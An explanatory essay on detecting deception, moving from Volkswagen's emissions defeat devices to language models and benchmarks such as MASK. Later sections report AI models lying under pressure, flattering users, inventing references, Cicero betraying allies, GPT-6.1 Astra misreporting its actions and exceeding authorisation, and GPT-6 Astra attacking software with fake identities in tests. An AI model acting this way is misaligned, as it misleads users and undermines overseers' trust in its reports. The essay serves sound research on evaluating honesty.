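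The European definition is almost the same. ICCT's *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (2016) calls the differences immaterial, although Volkswagen and other carmakers claimed that software illegal in America was either not a defeat device in Europe or a permitted one. Much of the dispute concerned the exception for preventing damage. *Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) says that European regulators usually accepted this excuse without question, while the EPA had published detailed guidance on when it applied.

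The criminal case did depend on what people had known and planned. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to three felonies, which the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* lists as conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. The company agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. Prosecutors also indicted six executives and employees, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, and in 2018 charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. IAV, a German engineering company, also pleaded guilty.

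The tool argument would hold responsible the people who wanted regulators to believe something false and used the cars to deceive them. It is less clear how to divide the blame among them. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created the device and Volkswagen then enabled it, so the people who wrote the rule and the people who filled in its numbers worked for different companies.

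### Searching for an unknown switch

The researchers in West Virginia could show that the cars behaved differently on the road, but not what triggered the change. Bernard and colleagues describe how to look for a trigger. Testers start with the official laboratory test and make it more like ordinary driving, ideally one change at a time. They also start on the road and gradually reproduce the laboratory's conditions. If the emissions jump after a single change, that change is a likely trigger, though a car may have several.

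Volkswagen's subsidiaries Audi and Porsche faced accusations that their cars used tilt and altitude to recognise a dynamometer. A magazine and a testing company tested this by putting a piece of wood under the wheels that stand still during the test, which tilted the car slightly. Its NOx emissions rose to 68 percent above the limit.

Bernard and colleagues tried their method on two Mercedes C-Class diesels. Both passed the official test with 15 percent to spare. On ordinary roads, one averaged 8.3 times the limit and the other 6.5 times. They then drove one car along the same route four times, and its emissions ranged from 2.6 to 7.3 times the limit. They concluded that the controls probably depended on the outside temperature, the engine temperature, and either a timer or the amount of cleaning fluid used so far. When several of these conditions were combined, emissions reached 20 times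 the limit.

They sort cars into four groups by what happens when a test leaves the official conditions and then returns to them:

| Emissions in official conditions | Outside them | After returning to them | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | no defeat device |
| low | high | low | possible defeat device, needs more tests |
| low | high | still high | defeat device very likely |
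| high | high | high | malfunction |

The last row describes the faulty sensor, which makes errors whether or not they serve a goal. The second row is hard to interpret because some increases have an innocent cause. A catalyst needs to warm up, and very high engine loads can damage it. An innocent increase should be gradual and end when its cause does, so emissions that stay high are suspicious.

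Physics can help when testers don't know the trigger. An engine that restarts while still hot should run cleaner than one that starts cold, because its catalyst is already warm. In American tests, diesels emitted on average only 15 percent as much NOx after a hot start as after a cold one. Most diesels tested in Europe emitted more after the hot start, and Bernard and colleagues think only a defeat device can explain this.

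*Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (2020) applied similar reasoning to a real car. The researchers drove altered versions of the official European test, including one that reordered some segments and one that ran the whole test twice. In the double test, the car cleaned its exhaust less well the second time, although the engine was already hot. They took the results as clear signs of "software doping", hidden functions that serve a manufacturer against the interests of the owner or the public.

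Researchers have tried to define a program without such functions. A rule that covers only official test conditions isn't enough, because, as *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) points out, a program that cheats everywhere else still satisfies it. The authors of that definition therefore extend the rule to conditions near the official ones. In symbols, if *s* is a standard input and *i* is any other input, the program P should satisfy

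$$\text{distance}(i,s)\le a\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\text{distance}\big(P(i),P(s)\big)\le b$$

For a car, *s* is the official pattern of speeds, and the distance between outputs is the difference in NOx emissions. Somebody has to choose *a* and *b*. If *a* allows speeds to differ by up to 10 km/h and *b* allows 80 extra milligrams of NOx per kilometre, then a car that emits 70 milligrams on the official test may emit up to 150 on any similar trip. The rule doesn't cover a car that switches its behaviour only when the speed differs by 11 km/h.

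More varied official tests help, but carmakers can prepare for those too. The European Union has added an on-road test and, since 2016, has required manufacturers to declare any changes to their emission controls, as *Manipulating vehicle emissions* describes. Bernard and colleagues warn that software could recognise the on-road test by its required order of city, rural and then motorway driving. It might also detect the measuring equipment on the back of the car. American regulators now run road tests and keep the exact method secret.

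### Changing what a lie would pay

An auditor can also hold the facts fixed and change the payoffs. Suppose he controls both numbers in the switching game, and the choosing version reads its payoffs from a file that he can edit. He first keeps X the same and changes Y from 0 to 1. Next, with Y still at 1, he deletes the bonus for the shifted bet, so that only a correct bet pays. With enough repetitions, he would see this:

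| Program | Same X, Y changed from 0 to 1 | Y still 1, bonus deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Always sends X | still true | still true |
| Faulty sensor | still 10% errors | still 10% errors |
| Loose wire | changes from true to false | still false |
| Fixed table | changes from true to false | still false |
| Choosing version | changes from true to false | changes back to true |

The first change shows whether the reports depend on anything besides the facts they are supposed to describe. This is better evidence than a log of past rounds, in which Y might happen to coincide with something that makes the program fail. The second change identifies the program that follows the payoff. It can't distinguish the fixed table from the loose wire, so the auditor has to find out how each device came to be the way it is. Sahbane and colleagues' check for small games calculates and compares payoffs, but it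 requires a complete model of the game.

Volkswagen's software would have given the same result as the fixed table, because it contained rules for recognising a test but no payoffs. By late 2015 the deception was costing the company billions, but cars already on the road still had the same software. US regulators approved the first modifications in January 2017.

Finding no lies is weaker evidence than finding one, because a program may lie only when the reward is large enough. A choosing version that subtracts 5 points from its payoff for every false report would tell the truth whenever lying gained it less than 5 points, so an auditor who offered it 2 points to lie would find it honest. The auditor would have to try every reward the program might meet in use, including some he can't provide. The program must also treat his offer as it would a real one. If a cue lets it distinguish trials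 from real use, he learns only how it behaves in trials. Testers of language models face the same problem.

### Reading the code

An auditor can tell whether a small program is honest by reading its code. He can compare each of the fixed table's six entries with the matching value of X. For the choosing version, he can work out its six reports and compare them in the same way. Unlike a sample of past rounds, this check covers inputs that have never come up, so it exposes a lie that the program has not yet had a reason to tell.

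No procedure can do this for every program. To see why, take any program P and build a reporter around it:

```
report_late(X, n):                  # n is the number of the round
    run program P for n steps
    if P has finished:  return (X + 1) mod 3
    else:               return X
```

In round 1 the reporter runs program P for one step, in round 2 for two steps, and so on. It tells the truth until a round has enough steps for P to finish, and lies from then on. If P never finishes, the reporter never lies. So a procedure that could tell whether any given reporter would ever lie could also tell whether any given program would ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every question about what a program outputs, except those with the same answer for all programs.

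Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows one that labels some programs "honest", others "dishonest" and the rest "don't know". A cautious buyer could accept only programs labelled "honest", and require suppliers to write code simple enough to be verified. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real engine computer has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could check them all, although there are usually far too many. Model checking explores a program's possible states systematically, and Hermanns, Biewer and colleagues survey ways of applying it to emission software.

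People who read real engine software face more ordinary obstacles. The code is usually secret and can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Felix Domke, who found the relevant part of Volkswagen's code, already knew to look for something that compared time with distance. Bernard and colleagues add that you can't tell from a suspicious setting how much pollution it causes, so somebody still has to measure the exhaust.

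The code may not even determine whether the device is active. Contag and colleagues found the test-detection code in six images for the Volkswagen Amarok from April 2013, but it was deactivated. An auditor who read Bosch's program without the carmaker's constants couldn't have told those cars from the ones that cheated.

CurveDiff, a tool by Contag and colleagues, searches for the device automatically. It looks for code that evaluates two different curves at the same value, such as the time since the start, and then checks whether another value, such as the distance driven, lies between the two results. It then compares the curves with known official tests. This is at least a hundred times faster than testing a car on a dynamometer, but it finds only devices that work this way.

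The Fiat 500X, for instance, had no such curves. Its parent company had said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. Contag and colleagues read the car's documents by hand and found two schedules for cleaning out the trap that stores NOx. One stopped applying 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, or once the car had burned 1.3 litres of fuel. The European test takes 20 minutes. They consider this a defeat device, although it never checks whether a test is under way. This device was easier to interpret than Volkswagen's "acoustic condition", because the documents label one schedule "homologation", the term for official approval, and the other "real driving".

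## Whether the same answer holds for language models

Every definition of deception in the earlier sections can apply to a language model, but it is harder to find out whether a model meets one. The switching reporter was easy to judge because anyone could read its payoffs, look up X in its record, and know that it was the same reporter in every round. A language model is a network of billions of numbers, adjusted in training to produce useful text, and it contains no written goal or record of what it holds true. The same model may also write as a tax adviser in one conversation and as a company's press officer in the next. Researchers have substitutes for the written goal, the record, and the constant identity, but each substitute makes the judgment less certain.

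### Finding a goal and a speaker

The easiest way to give a model a goal is to write one into its prompt, the text it works from. A tester can tell a model to sell a house and see whether it mentions the damp. This shows how the model pursues a goal it has been given, but not what it would pursue otherwise. To find that out, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked models about their preferences among several hundred outcomes. Ten of these were honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet with the cash inside, and ten were dishonest, such as falsifying a financial report. They used the answers to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. Models that put a higher value on the honest acts lied less often in a separate test, but the correlation was only moderate, and the models' statements about their preferences may also be false.

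A model's training also gives some evidence of whether it is honest, since a model tends to repeat whatever training rewarded. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company had another language model judge how severe an undesirable behaviour was, and reduced the reward accordingly. But a model still gets the full reward for a lie that the judge misses. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* warns that monitoring tools can encourage models to deceive the monitor in this way.

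The many speakers raise a different problem. A software company might give a model a report of a recent data loss and instruct it to tell customers that no data has ever gone missing. If the model complies, its answers contradict the report in its prompt. If another company gave the same model the same report without that instruction, the model would tell customers about the loss. So we have to judge the model together with its instructions, just as we have to judge the two halves of the split choosing version together. Under the tool argument, the company is the liar in this example. That argument helps less when nobody asked for a false answer and the situation merely made one convenient.

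### Asking with and without pressure

Ren and colleagues' test, MASK, covers both kinds of case. It gets at a model's record by asking the model the same thing twice, once with a reason to lie and once without. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. (It was 11.4 percent.) The test works in four steps:

1. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false answer would serve some purpose, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide.
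2. In separate conversations, the tester asks the plain question three times. For yes-or-no claims he adds two related questions. If all the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and otherwise it has none.
3. Another language model reads each response and works out which answer it commits to, if any.
4. A program compares the answer under pressure with the belief, and the belief with the truth.

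In about a quarter of the examples, the prompt contains the relevant facts, so the tester can skip the second step. These examples are most like the switching reporter, which had a record of X.

For the poverty question, the possible results include these:

| Asked plainly | Under pressure | Is the belief correct? | MASK's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 5% | above 5% | yes | honest |
| above 5% | not above 5% | yes | lie |
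| not above 5% | not above 5% | no | honest |
| not above 5% | above 5% | no | lie |
| above 5% | avoids the question | yes | evasion, not a lie |
| answers vary | not above 5% | no stable belief | not a lie |

The third row is an honest mistake, like the faulty sensor's. The fourth is like Sartre's prisoner, who tells the truth while trying to lie. A test that only checked answers against the facts would misclassify both.

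Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. Among the ten whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6 percent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0 percent. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 percent. No model gave a clearly honest answer in more than 46 percent of cases. These figures don't measure how often models lie in ordinary use, because people wrote the prompts to get the models of the time to lie.

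Models trained with more computing power knew more but were no more honest. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between computing power and correct beliefs was 0.87, while the correlation with honesty was −0.60. In the forum post that announced the benchmark, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, the team is confident only that honesty doesn't improve with scale, since other ways of scoring it weaken the negative correlation. The scoring could well produce some of the decline, because larger models answer the plain questions more consistently, and a small model without a stable belief can't be scored as contradicting it. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, one person's preview of a follow-up, describes seven newer models. Most fit the trend, but two that were among the most accurate were also much more honest than it predicts.

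Top scores have risen a great deal. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard reports the percentage of examples in which a model doesn't lie, using 500 unpublished examples so that developers can't train on them. The best score is 96.28%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning is in a statistical tie with it at 95.33%. Both are far above Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, at 72.27%, and Mistral Medium 3 scores only 42.60%. The best score has hardly changed since the September 2025 version, Scale AI's *MASK*, where it was 96.13%. The named models date from 2024 and 2025, so these results provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

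A MASK score is the percentage of responses in which a model doesn't lie. Scale Labs counts evasions and missing beliefs as not lying, and says that together they make up roughly 25 to 35 percent of responses. If they make up 25 percent of a model's responses, a score of 95 means it gave a clearly honest answer only 70 percent of the time. A model that evaded every question would score 100. When a reader objected, the team replied in the comments on *The MASK Benchmark* that a model which always evades tells no lies of commission. They granted that the test also counts lies of omission as evasions, although these affect what a user believes. So a file importer that lists eight successes and doesn't mention two failures could pass MASK.

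Developers have also begun to change the test. xAI used a modified version for Grok 4.20, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a section on a variant called "MASK-Rectified". Figures from altered versions aren't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

### What the listener ends up believing

MASK examines what the speaker says, but a model can mislead without contradicting itself. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the effect on the listener. In its experiments, two language models talked to each other. One had a goal and knew the facts, and the other believed what the first one said. In the four tasks, a seller tried to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist urged a patient to live more healthily, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two agents bargained over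 a set of items.

Each task has a list of facts. For each fact, a further language model estimates how likely the listener thinks it is, before and after the conversation. The measure, which they call belief misalignment, is the change in the listener's total error per message from the speaker:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i |\phi_i-b_i^{\text{after}}|-\sum_i |\phi_i-b_i^{\text{before}}|\right)$$

Here φ is 1 for a true fact and 0 for a false one, *b* is the listener's probability, and *n* is the number of messages. For example, a buyer is considering a house with a new roof and damp walls. He starts at 0.5 for both "the roof is new" and "the walls are dry", so his total error is 1. If the seller says that the walls are dry and the buyer moves to 0.9, his error becomes 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so the misalignment is 0.4. The seller could get the same result with a misleading truth, such as saying that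 the walls have fresh paint.

The measure has a weakness because it adds up the buyer's errors on all the facts. Suppose the seller truthfully says in the second message that the roof is new, and the buyer's belief in that also rises to 0.9. His error is then 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, the same as at the start, so the misalignment is zero even though he still wrongly believes that the walls are dry. As with the switching reporter's signals, we need to know which question the buyer cares about.

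Abdulhai and colleagues compared five measures of deception with the ratings of 20 people, who judged how deceptive the speaker was in 60 conversations. Belief misalignment had the highest correlation with the ratings, at 0.79. A measure of how far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction reached 0.74, and a count of false statements reached 0.61. With only 60 conversations, chance could explain the gap between the top two, but the results suggest that people judge deception by its effect on the listener as well as by the number of false statements.

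They then tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama 3.1, without telling them to deceive. The average misalignment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.41. The raw score is negative when a conversation leaves the listener better informed, so the meaning of 0.41 depends on where the rescaling puts zero. It is not a share of messages or listeners. The paper's more quotable figure, that models deceive in about 26 percent of their turns, appears to come from a different measure, the share of messages that a judge model labeled deceptive, which averages 26 percent over the four tasks.

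Further training to follow instructions had mixed effects. It raised the larger Llama's score from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.33 in the nutrition task. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that such training increases deception where deception helps with the task, but their figures only partly support this. In the bargaining game, where misleading the other side should also help, the larger model's score stayed at 0.31 and the smaller one's fell by half.

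Penalizing belief misalignment during training worked better than asking for honesty. In the house task, the larger Llama's misalignment score was 0.75 when its prompt told it to be truthful, no improvement on the 0.67 it scored without that instruction. When the researchers trained the smaller Llama with the penalty, its score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version. This left buyers better informed, but the seller's average reward for the task itself fell from 0.53 to 0.40.

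None of this distinguishes deception from honest mistakes. A seller who wrongly believes the walls are dry raises the buyer's error just as much as one who knows they are damp.

### Telling a strategy from a mistake

*AI Deception* uses three signs to distinguish deception from error, none of which depends on what the system knows or intends. The survey counts a false statement as deceptive if it becomes more likely as the reward for making it increases, if it recurs in similar situations and grows stronger over time, and if it produces the reward by changing what the receiver believes and does. The first sign distinguished the switching reporter from the faulty sensor.

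The survey describes three possibilities when a model makes up an academic reference. If the model has no access to the real literature and produces something that merely looks like a reference, that is an error. If the invented reference happens to impress a user, it is a lucky error. If the model reliably produces such references because they win trust, the survey calls it deception.

To find out whether a model invents references by mistake or to get a better grade, a tester could ask for exactly five references in every answer and change only how they affect the grade. If the model invents 8 percent of them whether or not references improve its grade, they look like errors. If it invents 20 percent when the grader only counts references and 1 percent when the grader looks each one up, the first sign of lying for a goal is present. The tester would then repeat the test in other subjects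 and show readers the same answers with and without the invented references, to see whether readers trust the answers more and rate them higher when the invented references are included.

Even then, the model might simply have taken more care when it expected checks. Following MASK's method, the tester can ask separately whether the paper exists. If the model consistently answers no, it contradicted its own belief when it cited the paper. If it consistently answers yes, carelessness is the better explanation.

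The survey also distinguishes deception from what philosophers call bullshit, or speech that is indifferent to the truth. On its account, an indifferent speaker may gain from a falsehood, but only by coincidence. This distinction is hard to apply to models trained on users' ratings. If users prefer answers with references, training can teach a model to supply them whether or not they exist. The model is then indifferent to the truth, but its false references reliably bring higher ratings. By the survey's reasoning, this counts as deception, as the fixed table does on the functional view. On the traditional view, the answer would depend on whether the model believed the reference was false.

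Flattery is a less settled case. The survey lists it as a form of deception, in which a model puts the user's approval ahead of accuracy. Suppose a model praises a poem when the user says he wrote it and criticises the same poem when he says a stranger did. If this happens with many poems, the first two signs are present. The third depends on the user. A user who submits the poem to a magazine because of the praise has acted on a false belief, and if he also rates the model highly, the model has gained. The praise doesn't mislead a user who takes it as politeness.

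Agreeing with a user can be honest. If a model changes its answer after a doctor disagrees, for example, it may have treated her opinion as evidence. MASK excludes prompts that include supposed new evidence because they could change what the model believes instead of tempting it to lie.

Some researchers would exclude flattery from *strategic* deception, because a model with a trained habit of agreeing might keep agreeing even when users disapprove. If a user tells the model that he gives low ratings for compliments and it still compliments him, its flattery is a habit rather than a strategy.

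### Looking for deception inside the network

All these tests rely on what a model says and does. A detector that identified deception from the network's internal activity would be more useful, since it might catch a model that behaves well only during tests. Sceptics doubt that anyone knows how to build one. Words like "believes" and "intends" describe a system as an agent, while the network's internal activity consists of calculations, and nobody has a general method for translating between the two.

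Sometimes the translation is simple. Researchers have found an internal quantity that reliably triggers a refusal, so they can check it to see whether a model is about to refuse a request. But an intention to deceive may be made up of several simpler states. A network may also store one fact in several ways and use a different one depending on how the user phrases the question. Some information may not be stored in any single place. In a chess program that searches through possible moves, for example, only the search as a whole establishes that one move is better than another.

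This can happen even in a few lines of code. The choosing version of the switching reporter has no variable called "lying", so someone who searched for one would be wrongly reassured.

A strategic deceiver needs some model of the world, of itself and of what the user thinks, along with a goal that lasts long enough to plan for. Researchers could look for each of these separately. This seems sensible, but finding all of them wouldn't prove deception, because a good teacher has them too.

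Another reply is that we can influence honesty without a full theory of it. Ren and colleagues recorded the internal activity of two older Llama models when instructed to be honest and when instructed to be dishonest, then trained the models towards the honest pattern. This raised their honesty scores by 6.6 and 13.1 percentage points, so something in the network evidently affects how often it lies. But just adding an instruction to be honest raised the scores by 12.2 and 8.8 points, and neither method came close to eliminating lies.

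Even a promising detector would need testing on examples that someone can confidently label honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers don't yet have enough such examples. They consider several workarounds and find them valuable but insufficient on their own.

MASK shows why good labels are hard to get. It assumes from the situation that the model intends to mislead, without checking whether it does. Roughly 15 to 25 percent of the prompts in most of its categories, and about half of those asking for disinformation, explicitly request the false statement. A model that complies may be deceiving a future reader, but it may also be following instructions or playing a role. A detector trained on these examples could therefore detect obedience instead of deception.

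Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question that removed the pressure and asked whether it had lied. When evasive answers were excluded, its replies agreed with MASK's labels 83.6 percent of the time. They note that some disagreement may come from the model staying in its role. The agreement supports the claim that the statements contradict what the model otherwise says. It is weaker evidence about intention, because anyone who knew the facts could identify the false statements from the same transcript.

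A different approach is to create models whose dishonesty is known in advance, which solves the labelling problem for those models. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* mentions that Anthropic's alignment team published tests of lie detection on a set of dishonest models in November 2025. It is an open question whether a detector that works on such models would also recognise a lie that nobody built into a model on purpose.

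*AI Deception* points out that even when a model writes in its reasoning that it is going to mislead someone, it remains uncertain whether the text reflects a genuine intention. The tester has usually written the scenario, including the temptation and the model's role, so the scenario may account for much of what the model writes. The tester can reduce this problem by removing the payoff, as the auditor did with the choosing version, and seeing whether the false statements disappear.

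### Reports about a model's own plans and actions

A statement about the future creates a further difficulty, because the speaker can make it false by acting differently later. Cicero, the Diplomacy player that Meta released in 2022, is an early example. Its designers made its messages fit the moves it planned at that moment, and described it as largely honest. But it revised its plans after every message, and nothing bound it to its earlier promises. It could truthfully promise support and attack the same player minutes later. It sometimes did worse, as Park and colleagues show with a case in which it planned the betrayal before making the promise. Even without such cases, an ally can rely little on promises from a player that replans constantly, and an honest player would at least warn an ally when its plan changed.

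Reports about past actions are easier to check, since an agent that uses software tools leaves a log. The most prominent case of 2026 centred on such reports. On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests Astra didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

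OpenAI reportedly measured a mismatch between the model's actions and its account of them, and a separate failure to stay within its instructions. The news reports give no rates and don't name the tests, so it is hard to say how much worse the model was, particularly because OpenAI had updated some of its alignment evaluations on September 22, according to its system card for the earlier GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026). The reports also don't say whether the false accounts favoured the model. A model that loses track of a long task will sometimes leave out successes as well as failures, whereas one that has learned to please will mostly leave out failures.

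There is some reason to suspect the second. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. If training rewards a model for finishing, and the grader relies partly on the model's own account, a false claim to have finished earns the same reward as a true one. This explanation is a guess, and OpenAI has said it will look for the cause.

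The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published more detailed results on GPT-6 Astra itself. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, AISI ran simulated security exercises in which the model could attack software that other programs depend on, although this was outside its instructions. It completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages don't measure how often the models lied, but in some runs GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers and posted comments from fake accounts.

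A fake identity is stronger evidence of deception than a wrong summary, because it seems useful only if somebody believes it. On the behavioural view, the next step would be to test whether the model still invents one when the developers accept its code from anyone. AISI cautioned that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off during these tests and that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. A model that thinks the developers are fictional may not be trying to make anyone believe anything, so on the traditional view it is unclear whether it is deceiving them. AISI still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions, which doesn't require deciding what the model believed.

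OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further with rewards for correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Whether this makes the model's reports more honest will depend on whether the grader checks them against a complete log of the model's actions or sees only the reports.
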